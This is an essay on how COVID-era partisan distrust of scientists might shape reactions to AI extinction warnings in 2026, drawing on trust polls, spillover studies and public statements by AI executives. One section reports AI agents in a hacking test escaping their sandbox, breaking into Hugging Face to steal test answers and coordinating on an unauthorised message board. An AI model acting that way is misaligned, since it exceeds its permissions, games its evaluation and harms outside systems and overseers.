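# COVID-era distrust of experts and the politics of AI risk

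## The pandemic disputes over experts and the AI warnings of 2026

During the COVID-19 pandemic, trust in scientists and health officials in the United States split along party lines. Republicans lost much of their trust between the spring of 2020 and the end of 2021 and have regained little of it since, while Democrats kept most of theirs. In the summer of 2026, the public heard warnings from another group of specialists, researchers and chief executives at the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time). They said the technology could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, unless someone restrains it or makes it safe. Public claims of this kind are called AI safety warnings.

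In both the pandemic and the AI debate of 2026, experts described a danger that most people could not check for themselves and proposed remedies that would limit what others may do. Even so, people who felt misled in 2020 may not dismiss the AI warnings, because the pandemic produced several disputes, with different objectors and different grievances, and some of those grievances are against technology companies as much as scientists.

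### The pandemic controversies

The first dispute was over masks. In late February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told the public on Twitter to stop buying them and said that they did not protect ordinary people from the virus. Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and became the government's best-known scientific spokesman, gave similar advice on television in March. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, recommended cloth face coverings for everyone in public. Officials cited new evidence that people without symptoms spread the virus. Fauci added in June that they had also worried about leaving hospitals short of masks. This gave critics their strongest argument, because it suggested that officials had shaded a factual claim to influence behaviour. Many states and cities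 later made masks compulsory. By then the objectors included Republican governors, some of whom banned local mask mandates, and parents who doubted the case for masking small children.

Governments issued stay-at-home orders in the same weeks. California issued the first statewide order on 19 March 2020, more than forty states had one by early April, and Boris Johnson's government locked down the United Kingdom from 23 March. The American orders typically limited gatherings, including worship in many places, and closed businesses that officials considered non-essential. Protesters, a few of them armed, went to state capitols in April. President Donald Trump encouraged them, although his own administration had advised people to stay at home. Shop owners and churches also objected, and in November 2020 the Supreme Court blocked New York's caps on attendance at religious services.

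The number of deaths the orders prevented is still disputed, but some of the anger had little to do with that. People who had made sacrifices to follow the rules noticed when experts and officials seemed to make exceptions. In June 2020 more than a thousand American health workers and academics signed an open letter that supported the mass protests over the killing of George Floyd and treated them differently from the earlier protests against lockdown. In Britain, Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings drove about 260 miles to his family's property during the first lockdown, and the police later fined Johnson himself over a gathering in Downing Street.

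Nearly all American schools closed in March 2020, and few people objected. The dispute began that summer, after it had become clear that children rarely fell seriously ill and the American Academy of Pediatrics had urged districts to aim to have pupils physically present. Florida ordered its schools to open in August. Many big-city districts, most of them in Democratic areas, taught online into the spring of 2021, and teachers' unions argued that the buildings were unsafe. Parents, by no means all of them Republicans, led the opposition. Emails made public in 2021 showed that the CDC had used wording from the American Federation of Teachers, a union, in its reopening guidance. In England, the government closed schools to most pupils for a second time in January 2021, after many primary schools had opened for one day of term.

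By the autumn of 2020 the dispute had spread to scientists. On 4 October Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard signed the Great Barrington Declaration, named after the Massachusetts town where the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, had hosted them. They argued that lockdowns were doing grave harm to health and schooling, above all among the poor, and that COVID was more than a thousand times as likely to kill the old and infirm as the young. They therefore wanted governments to shield the vulnerable and let everyone else live normally, so that immunity would build up through infection among people at low risk, an approach they called "focused protection".

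Most public health bodies rejected the plan. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), called it unethical to let the virus spread. The John Snow Memorandum, a reply by a group of researchers in *The Lancet*, argued that nobody could isolate the vulnerable from an epidemic spreading around them and that immunity might not last. Sceptics later gave less weight to these arguments on the merits than to an email. Four days after the declaration appeared, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to Fauci and others about its three "fringe epidemiologists" and called for a "quick and devastating published take down" of its premises. The email became public in December 2021. Collins was asking for a rebuttal, which is what scientists are supposed to write, but he sounded like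 a man defending a policy, and he controlled a great deal of research money. In March 2025 the Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of the NIH.

A similar dispute arose over the origin of the virus. In February 2020 a group of 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning what they called conspiracy theories that the virus did not have a natural origin. The statement did not disclose that its organiser, Peter Daszak, ran a body that had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In March five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not find any laboratory-based scenario plausible, but private messages that surfaced in 2023 showed that some of them had taken such a scenario more seriously while drafting the paper. Republican politicians, Senator Tom Cotton among the first, had pressed the possibility of a laboratory accident early on.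 Much of the press treated it as a fringe idea until May 2021, when eighteen scientists called in *Science* for a proper inquiry into both explanations. The matter remained unsettled in 2025. In January the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence, and in June a WHO advisory group said that the available evidence leaned towards an animal source and that China had not shared the data that might decide the question.

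Social media companies then turned these disputes into one about speech. Facebook announced in February 2021 that it would remove claims that the virus was man-made, and dropped the rule in May. YouTube took down a video in which Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, discussed masks and lockdowns with the three signatories of the Great Barrington Declaration. The companies said they were following the guidance of health authorities. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals, including Bhattacharya and Kulldorff, sued federal officials for pressing the companies to suppress lawful posts. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, told Congress that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed his staff and that he regretted not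 speaking up.

Governments imposed vaccine mandates through employers. In September 2021 President Joe Biden ordered federal employees to get vaccinated and announced a rule requiring vaccination or weekly testing at every employer with at least 100 workers, which covered about 84 million people. Republican-led states, business groups and religious objectors sued. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the rule for large employers but allowed another for health workers. Some people objected only because they had recovered from the disease and thought their immunity should count. Officials had justified mandates partly as a way to protect others, and that justification weakened as new variants spread among the vaccinated, even though the vaccines still prevented severe illness. England required care-home staff to be vaccinated from November 2021 and dropped a plan to extend the rule across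 the National Health Service a few months later.

### Trust in scientists by party

Polls can't show which of these disputes reduced trust, since their questions are mostly about scientists in general, but they do show when trust fell and among whom. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the best interests of the public: a great deal, a fair amount, not too much, or none at all. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, give the results up to October 2025. The figures below are the percentages who chose one of the two higher answers, with independents counted under the party they lean to.

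| Date of survey | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 82 | 91 |
| April 2020 | 85 | 91 |
| November 2020 | 77 | 91 |
| December 2021 | 63 | 90 |
| September 2022 | 63 | 89 |
| October 2023 | 61 | 86 |
| October 2024 | 66 | 88 |
| October 2025 | 65 | 90 |

Republicans trusted scientists slightly more in the first weeks of the pandemic than a year earlier. Their confidence then fell by 22 points in twenty months. Nearly two thirds of that fall came after November 2020, in the year when vaccines arrived, mandates followed and Biden succeeded Trump. The rest came in the year of the first lockdowns.

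Republican confidence in scientists was no higher in October 2025, with Trump back in office, than a year before. This suggests that the loss of confidence had become more lasting than a reaction to scientists advising a Democratic government. Other answers in the same survey did shift with the change of president. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Democrats who said the country was losing ground in science rose by 28 points, while the share of Republicans who said so fell by 12.

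The research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago uses a different question in its General Social Survey, which it has run since 1972. It asks whether people have a great deal of confidence, only some or hardly any in those "running" the scientific community. In 2018, 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans said a great deal, according to *Major declines in the public's confidence in science* (2023), an analysis from AP-NORC, the polling centre that NORC runs with the Associated Press. In 2021 the figures were 64 and 34 per cent, according to the centre's *Amidst the pandemic, confidence in the scientific community becomes increasingly polarized* (2022). By 2022 Democrats were back near their 2018 level, while Republicans had dropped to 22 per cent, about half of theirs. Some of the movement may come from a change in method during the pandemic, when NORC went from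 interviewing in person to a mixture of visits and web forms, but that change would be unlikely to affect one party so much more than the other.

Confidence in medicine is perhaps the better measure of the pandemic's own effect, because the parties started at about the same level. In 2018, 38 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in medicine. AP-NORC found that by 2022 the Republican figure had fallen to 26 per cent, while the Democratic figure had not changed significantly. The share of all adults with a great deal of confidence in education also fell over the same years, from 25 to 19 per cent, and Republicans accounted for a good part of the decline.

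Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, published a survey series in which high trust in scientists fell between 2020 and 2025 from 54 to 26 per cent among Republicans and from 67 to 50 per cent among Democrats. The Pew data show steadier Democratic trust overall, but the two sources mostly agree if only Pew's strongest answer is counted. The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence in scientists rose temporarily to 55 per cent in November 2020 and was down to 44 per cent by October 2025, almost exactly its January 2019 level.

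The word "distrust" can also mislead when applied to Republicans. In Pew figures that the Aspen Institute published, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in scientists rose from 18 per cent in January 2019 to 38 per cent in October 2023, which is still a minority, though a large one. Among all Americans, scientists remain level with the military at the top of Pew's list of eight groups. In October 2025, 77 per cent expressed at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 37 per cent for business leaders and 27 per cent for elected officials.

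Conservatives' confidence in science also began falling before the pandemic. In *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere*, the sociologist Gauchat (2012) analyzed answers to the General Social Survey question from some 30,000 respondents between 1974 and 2010. Conservatives started the period with more confidence in science than liberals or moderates and ended it with the least. After controlling for age, education, income, religion and other factors, he found no significant change in the other two groups. A slow, continuous decline among conservatives fitted the data better than sudden drops with Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and George W. Bush's presidency. Confidence also fell among conservatives with university degrees, so lack of schooling did not explain the decline.

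Part of Gauchat's explanation is that conservatives increasingly encountered science through regulation. From the 1970s, American agencies relied on scientists to justify rules about pollution and workplace safety, and conservatives generally oppose such rules. If he is right, conservatives had reasons to be wary of experts calling for restrictions well before the pandemic.

The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's values shape their views of risk, objected that the study rests on a single answer to one part of one survey question and cannot measure trust in science at all. The objection has some force, because over the whole period 41 per cent of respondents gave the top answer, 46 per cent said "only some" and under 7 per cent said "hardly any", so conservatives who stopped giving the top answer did not necessarily become hostile to science. Still, conservatives'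 move from first place to last over 36 years needs some explanation, and the same objection does not apply to the Pew figures after 2020, in which the negative answers themselves doubled.

Gauchat found an ideological divide in trust in science but no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats over the period he studied. According to *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Republicans expressed more trust in science than Democrats until about 2000 and fell behind only around 2008. The gap between the parties on the General Social Survey grew from about 10 points in 2018 to 31 in 2022. The pandemic therefore widened a recent party divide that had grown out of an older ideological one. *The widening political divide over science*, a preprint that extends Gauchat's analysis to 2024, reports continuing declines among conservatives, Republicans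 and regular churchgoers, and a more recent decline among moderates.

### The warnings of July to September 2026

AI safety warnings were already familiar by then. In March 2023 an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. That May, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The new element in the summer of 2026 was an actual incident.

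On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent, a program that pursues a task on its own over many steps, had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had been taking an internal test of hacking skill, according to OpenAI (2026), and the company had deliberately loosened their usual refusals to see what they could do. They escaped the closed test environment on to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, then investigated. It found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, rather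 than the one or two reported earlier, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, announced at about the same time that its models had also got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, PBS reported.

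In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. He wrote on the social network X that the AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model, and he said that the people doing such work sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post had more than 115 million views by 9 September and that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. He therefore gave up a stake that would have let him profit if his warning had advertised the product, as people commonly suspect AI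 safety warnings of doing.

Several of the colleagues who answered him did not disagree. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind today's AI, told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. These are personal judgements. No data set yields such a number the way hospital records yield a virus's death rate, so listeners have little to go on except the standing and motives of the person offering it.

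On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He writes that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents with the same disposition might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

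Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators standing, employee-like access to its work so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, which would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting model training. He also says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Anticipating criticism, he notes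 that earlier calls for regulation drew accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means bending rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

His two best-known competitors backed him the same day. Day (2026) reported in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms, while Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), Altman also wrote that weekend that no competitive pressure on America could justify recklessness, and that the companies would need their government's help to coordinate internationally. The president responded on Monday by calling AI risks a "hoax".

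## What carryover means and how it could be detected

Some of the voters who agreed with Trump that AI risks were a hoax may have had the pandemic in mind, while others would have agreed with him even if COVID had never happened. Both groups give pollsters the same answer, so the claim that COVID distrust now shapes how people receive AI warnings needs a definition that distinguishes between them.

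Carryover is the effect that attitudes formed in pandemic disputes have on how a person later judges AI warnings, apart from the effects of party and of attitudes held before the pandemic. It is a kind of spillover, in which an attitude towards one object changes attitudes towards another. Most research on spillover from the pandemic looks at closely related objects, such as COVID vaccines and influenza vaccines. Health officials and computer scientists are much less closely related.

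Suppose a woman came out of 2021 convinced that health officials had lied to her. Carryover is the difference between her current view of AI warnings and the view she would hold if she had lived through the same years, with the same party and temperament, without reaching that conclusion. Nobody can observe that second view directly, so researchers can only approximate the difference by comparing people who were alike in 2019 and then reacted differently to the pandemic.

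The difference can be in either direction. If her grievance is against Facebook as well as the officials, she may be more willing to believe that technology companies are reckless, and that would also count as carryover.

A study that compares only people who share a party in 2026 would remove part of the pandemic's effect along with the effect of party, because a few people changed party over lockdowns or mandates. Researchers would do better to match people on the party and level of trust they reported before 2020.

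### Four explanations that look like carryover

In a clear case of carryover, a conservative enters 2020 with about as much trust in scientists as his neighbours have. After the reversal over masks and a year of closed schools, he concludes that experts distort facts to get the behaviour they want. In 2026 he dismisses experts' warnings about AI for the same reason. If there are many like him, a survey that has followed the same people since 2019 will find that those who lost trust in health officials in 2020 and 2021 dismiss AI warnings more often than people of the same party who started with the same trust and kept it.

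A man whose distrust is older than COVID can arrive at the same position without having learned anything from the pandemic. He has resented government scientists since the fights over pollution rules that Gauchat described, and that resentment is why he disbelieved Fauci in 2020 and disbelieves Amodei in 2026. Researchers who had only a 2026 survey would mistake this for carryover. If they also had a record of his trust in 2019, they could compare him with people who were equally distrustful then, and his COVID views would no longer predict his AI views.

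Only a minority of sceptics reject expert warnings in general. Clulow and Reiner (2024), in *How to distinguish climate sceptics, antivaxxers, and persistent sceptics*, surveyed about 16,000 adults in eight countries, including the United States and Britain, on one day in February 2021. They counted as sceptics only those who said that climate change posed no threat to their country or that they would definitely refuse a COVID vaccine. In their main analysis, 816 people rejected only the vaccine, 796 rejected only the climate warning and 203 rejected both. One in five of the firm vaccine refusers therefore also dismissed climate change, compared with about 6 per cent of everyone else. This association is strong, but differences between the countries may explain some of it. The 203 who rejected both were further to the right on average and had less trust in scientists, government and television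 news. Clulow and Reiner suggest that these people share a general sceptical outlook, but a single survey cannot show whether that outlook came before the pandemic.

Leader cues can also link opinions about COVID and AI. These are signals from a party's prominent figures about which position belongs to their side. A Republican may have had no opinion about AI catastrophe until the president gave him one in September 2026, and his opinions about COVID may have come from the same source. Researchers can recognise him by timing, because his opinion moves when the leader speaks and would move back if the leader changed position.

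Something like this happened in South Korea. According to *Political construction of risk perception and preventive behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic*, conservatives rated the spread of COVID as slightly more serious than progressives did while the progressive Moon Jae-in was president. After the conservative Yoon Suk-yeol took over, progressives rated it as more serious than conservatives did. Deep-seated views about science are unlikely to explain such a quick reversal, although some respondents may have been rating the government more than the virus. Comparing countries can serve the same purpose. *Politicization of COVID-19 health-protective behaviors in the United States* argues that if liberals and conservatives differed in their view of the threat only in America, political messaging is a more likely cause than ideology. For AI, the equivalent test would be whether conservatives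 also dismiss warnings about its risks in countries where no conservative leader has called those warnings a hoax.

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. For example, a conservative who hears that AI is dangerous and that governments should limit its development may dislike the limits, and so look harder for flaws in the claim about the danger and find some. This can happen without any influence from the pandemic. Researchers test for it by pairing the same danger with different remedies and measuring whether belief in the danger changes.

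Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, did this with climate change. Their participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, together with a proposed remedy. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22 per cent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, and 55 per cent did when it was free-market innovation in green technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the problem of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

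Experiments of this kind can show cause, at least for what people say they believe. But these were small, with samples of between 120 and 188 people according to Duke Today, so each percentage for Republicans probably comes from a few dozen people. The direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size, since a bigger study might well find a gap of less than 33 points.

Opinions about COVID show the same effect, which makes carryover harder to isolate. *Not My Pandemic* (2021) reports an experiment in which 438 Americans watched a short video that stressed either government regulation or market competition as the way out of the pandemic. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease after the video about regulation, though this appeared in only one of the two death-toll estimates that participants gave. Liberals were less supportive of emergency authorisation of vaccines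 after the video about markets. A person who dislikes regulation could therefore have played down COVID in 2020 and AI in 2026 without the first judgement influencing the second.

The two explanations can also combine. Lockdowns may have turned a mild dislike of emergency rules into a strong one, and carryover would then work through solution aversion. Researchers could check by running the experiment on people whose views of government restrictions were recorded both before and after 2020. If carryover occurred, the choice of remedy should matter most for those whose dislike of restrictions grew.

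Finally, a speaker may compare AI rules to lockdowns even though the pandemic did not influence his views. For example, a lobbyist who has opposed technology regulation since 2010 may bring up COVID only because his audience remembers it. His record before 2020 would show that his position predates the pandemic. A count of speeches that mention COVID and AI together therefore measures how popular the comparison is, but is weak evidence of what formed the speakers' views. The comparison may still produce carryover in a listener, if it reminds her of her resentment of lockdowns and she applies that resentment to AI. An experiment could test for this by adding a mention of COVID to half the copies of an AI warning and comparing readers' responses.

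### A worked example with invented figures

Polls usually report opinion by party, and readers can easily take a party gap as a sign of carryover. The invented figures in this table show the percentage of people who worry about an AI catastrophe in two cases. Each case has 900 Republicans, 600 of whom opposed lockdowns.

| Group (invented figures) | Case A: % worried | Case B: % worried |
|---|---|---|
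| Republicans who opposed lockdowns (600) | 49 | 42 |
| Republicans who did not (300) | 52 | 66 |
| All Republicans (900) | 50 | 50 |
| Democrats | 66 | 66 |

The two cases would look the same in a poll that reported only the last two rows, since both have a party gap of 16 points. In Case A, Republicans who opposed lockdowns worry almost as much as other Republicans. If they worried exactly as much, the Republican figure would rise from 50 to 52 per cent and the gap would still be 14 points, so attitudes to lockdowns account for only 2 of the 16 points. Something else about the parties has to explain the rest. In Case B, Republicans who did not oppose lockdowns worry just as much as Democrats, so carryover could explain the entire gap.

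Even in Case B, carryover need not explain any of the difference between lockdown opponents and other Republicans. Suppose a survey in 2019 had found that 80 per cent of the Republicans who would later oppose lockdowns already distrusted scientists, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Suppose too that 34 per cent of the distrustful and 74 per cent of the trusting now worry about AI, whatever they thought of lockdowns. Then 42 per cent of lockdown opponents (0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 74) and 66 per cent of the others (0.2 × 34 + 0.8 × 74) would worry about AI, as in the table. Carryover would be zero, because distrust from before the pandemic would explain the whole difference.

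The opposite error, missing carryover that exists, is also possible. In Case A, the pandemic might have made half of the lockdown opponents contemptuous of AI experts and the other half afraid of technology companies. These effects would nearly cancel in the average, and only asking people for their reasons would reveal them.

### Spillover to other vaccines, to pets and to other scientists

In *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?*, Motta (2023) ranks methods for detecting spillover. Surveys that return to the same people over time come first, because fixed differences between people, such as race, cannot explain a change within one person. Next come experiments, which can prompt randomly chosen participants to think about COVID before they answer questions about something else. These show whether spillover can occur but are a poor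 guide to how much occurs in ordinary life. One-time surveys come last because they can't show which attitude came first or rule out a third factor that influenced both.

The best evidence of the first kind suggests that confidence in influenza vaccines rose during the pandemic. In *Spillover effects of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Soveri, Karlsson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 205 Finnish adults in 2019 and again in spring 2020, and 197 Finnish parents in 2018 and again in summer 2021. Both groups came to see influenza vaccines as safer and more beneficial. The largest changes were close to half a standard deviation, which psychologists regard as medium-sized. Trust in health professionals on vaccine matters also rose by about a third of a standard deviation among the adults surveyed in 2020, but showed no change among the parents surveyed in 2021.

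Since everyone in Finland lived through the pandemic, Soveri and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison and could not say which part of the experience changed people's minds. Their respondents also favoured vaccines from the start. A smaller American study had a similar result. *Decrease in Overall Vaccine Hesitancy in College Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* followed 192 students in Utah, and the share who said the pandemic had made them more likely to vaccinate in general rose from 32 to 44 per cent between two surveys.

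Averages like these can hide a split between the parties. *No negative effect of mentioning COVID-19 vaccine in influenza vaccine encouragements* (Viskupič and Wiltse, 2025) cites research from the pandemic in which intention to get an influenza vaccine rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. Viskupič and Wiltse looked for the effect in their own experiment in South Dakota in April 2024. They wrote to 15,600 registered voters and analysed answers from 591. One group read nothing, another read a message about the benefits of influenza vaccination, and a third read the same message with a note that people could have the COVID vaccine at the same time.

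Mentioning COVID did not detectably reduce people's willingness to get an influenza vaccine. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average stated likelihood of getting one was 3.6 both in the group that read nothing and in the group that read about COVID. Among Republicans the averages were 3.1 and 3.3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The estimate is imprecise, however, and is compatible with either a 40 per cent fall or a rise of about 70 per cent in the odds of a more favourable answer.

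Viskupič and Wiltse treat the result as evidence against spillover, but they tested only whether a reminder of COVID changes an answer on the spot. Four years after the pandemic began, a voter whose opinion of all vaccines had already worsened would give the same answer with or without the reminder. Another of their results fits spillover better. People with more COVID vaccinations were more willing to have an influenza vaccine, even with party, trust in government and the previous season's influenza vaccination held constant. Carryover would produce this pattern, in which a choice made during the pandemic predicts a later attitude over and above party, but so would a liking for vaccines that goes back to childhood.

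The findings on childhood vaccines are less consistent. The Finnish parents rated them nearly half a standard deviation safer in 2021 than in 2018. Among the adults surveyed in 2020, perceived safety did not change and perceived benefit fell very slightly. For the United States, Motta used reports of side effects from the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as a rough gauge of public fear, drawing on a federal database that accepts reports without first verifying them. He compared the eight most Republican states with the eight most Democratic ones between 2006 and 2022. The Republican states had always had more reports per person, and the gap widened after COVID vaccines became widely available in March 2021. Motta calls the evidence preliminary. Only one of his four tests was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the data cannot show who changed their minds or why.

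Distrust of human vaccines may even have carried over to pet vaccines. *Sick as a Dog?* (Motta, Motta and Stecula, 2023) surveyed 2,200 American adults and found that 53 per cent of the dog owners among them doubted that vaccines for dogs were safe, effective or necessary. Owners with negative views of human vaccines were more likely to have these doubts. YouGov ran the survey in March and April 2023, according to Boston University's *Nearly Half of Dog Owners Are Hesitant to Vaccinate Their Pets*. Without an earlier survey of the same owners, there is no way to tell how many already had these doubts in 2019. *The relationship between personal COVID-19 vaccination decisions and cattle vaccination practices* found a link between the two among beef producers in South Dakota. It also cites a study in which UK pet vaccinations following a visit to the vet declined between 2016 and 2022, but four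 of those years came before the pandemic, and missed appointments during lockdown could account for some of the later decline.

For AI, the most useful evidence is about trust in scientists who had nothing to do with the pandemic. In June 2021, Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues asked about 2,000 British adults whether their trust in several kinds of scientist had changed since the pandemic began (*Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, 2023). For "scientists" in general, 33 per cent reported more trust, 7 per cent less and 60 per cent no change. For geneticists, whose work had contributed to the response, 79 per cent reported no change. For geologists, included as a control, the figure was 90 per cent.

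The pandemic's effect on trust therefore fell off quickly in fields less related to it. If AI researchers are like geologists, there may be little carryover to find. They may differ, though, because geologists were not asking governments to restrain a technology, and such a demand might remind people of lockdowns. The study also relied on people's memory of how they had felt before the pandemic, and it was done in Britain while the vaccine programme was going well.

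Radrizzani and colleagues also found that people who remembered distrusting science before the pandemic were the most likely to say that they now trusted it less. Political attitudes did not predict the change. COVID seems to have deepened these people's existing distrust, so only part of their present distrust is new. Only that part could contribute to carryover, and a survey that began in 2021 could not measure it separately.

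### Conservatives' aversion to using AI

To detect carryover, researchers also need to know what conservatives would have thought of AI without COVID-era distrust of experts. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) provides a partial answer. Its five studies, published in December 2021, eleven months before the release of ChatGPT, found that conservatives were somewhat warier of AI than liberals.

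In the first study, 400 people recruited online rated how comfortable they would be relying on AI. More socially conservative people were less comfortable with it for medical diagnosis and driverless cars, even after Castelo and Ward allowed for age, sex, income and education. The standardised coefficients were −0.13 and −0.19, where 0 means no relationship and −1 roughly a perfect inverse one. Conservatives also saw both uses as riskier, which statistically accounted for most of their discomfort. On its own, conservatism explained no more than 4 per cent of the variation in comfort.

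The second study asked 417 people how far they would trust AI with 27 tasks. Conservatism predicted slightly lower trust for tasks with serious consequences, such as flying a plane (a coefficient of −0.04), but made no difference for trivial ones, such as recommending music. In the third study, with 502 people, conservatism predicted greater perceived risk from a self-driving car but not from a music recommender. Castelo and Ward then tried to win conservatives over to AI in healthcare with two arguments, one based on purity, tradition and patriotic loyalty and the other on fairness and care. Among 188 conservatives, average support was nearly the same for both, at 6.23 and 6.26.

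Castelo and Ward point out that they measured conservatism and did not manipulate it, so their main results are correlations. They also studied aversion to using AI, which is different from belief in AI safety warnings. A person can refuse to ride in a driverless car and still think talk of extinction absurd. In the first study, all 400 participants read before answering that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and hurt people. Conservatives still did not rate reliance on AI in general as significantly riskier than liberals did. Their wariness seems to have been more about uses such as driverless cars and AI doctors than about AI taking over.

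If that wariness lasted into 2026, it would have pushed conservatives towards taking AI warnings seriously, the opposite of what distrust of experts would do. The two effects could offset each other, so a poll in which the parties worry equally about AI would not rule out carryover.

Castelo and Ward did not ask about COVID, and none of the spillover studies described above covered AI. Because these studies lack both sets of answers from the same people, they can suggest how large carryover might be but cannot measure it. Measuring it directly would require going back to people who reported their party and their trust in scientists before 2020, and their view of lockdowns during the pandemic. Researchers would now ask them about AI catastrophe and randomly vary the proposed remedy.

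## Whether AI experts are distrusted in the way health officials were

Polls about AI measure opinion of the technology, not trust in the people who warn about it. Distrust of health officials is most likely to carry over to those people if listeners see them as the same sort of expert. Fauci did research, ran an institute that funded other people's research, and gave advice that governors and school boards turned into rules, whereas in the AI debate different people do these jobs.

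### Officials, academics and company insiders

People who distrust officials usually suspect them of exaggerating a danger to win obedience or more power. That suspicion justifies close scrutiny of any proposal for a new AI agency, but it is a poor reason to doubt a retired academic who would not run the agency. In the United States in late 2026, distrust of officials could even make someone take AI risk more seriously. The most powerful official in the country was calling the risk a hoax, and a voter who concluded in 2020 that governments misrepresent the facts to suit themselves might distrust that reassurance too.

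Academic scientists cannot close a school or ban an AI model. People who distrust them think they follow fashion, lean left or tell their funders what they want to hear. If they are right, a forecast such as Hinton's 10 per cent deserves less weight, though the true figure need not be lower, since experts can collectively underestimate a risk as easily as exaggerate it. Reports of past events are less open to this doubt. People can accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without trusting a professor's judgement, because both companies said so. Research cited in *Public perception of scientists* found that conservatives think well of scientific research but badly of the scientific community, so some of them may accept that the break-in happened and still reject the forecast.

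Company scientists and executives sell the technology they warn about, and distrust of them can lead to opposite conclusions. One listener may decide that Amodei exaggerates the danger to make his product look powerful, while another decides that a man building something he thinks could kill everyone should not be left unsupervised. Both would tell a pollster that they have no trust in AI executives. The pandemic's vaccine makers are only a partial parallel, because they said their products were safe, and the obvious conclusion for people who disbelieved them was that the vaccines were unsafe.

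Americans do distinguish between such groups, as Pew's figures showed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found much the same in February 2025. According to its *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026), 70 per cent trusted scientists at least a moderate amount, compared with 36 per cent for elected officials and 30 per cent for business leaders. SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies* (2026) reports that a year later the public had significantly more confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. But in the same month, 45 per cent did not trust vaccine scientists to be open about who paid for their work.

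### How Americans rate AI scientists

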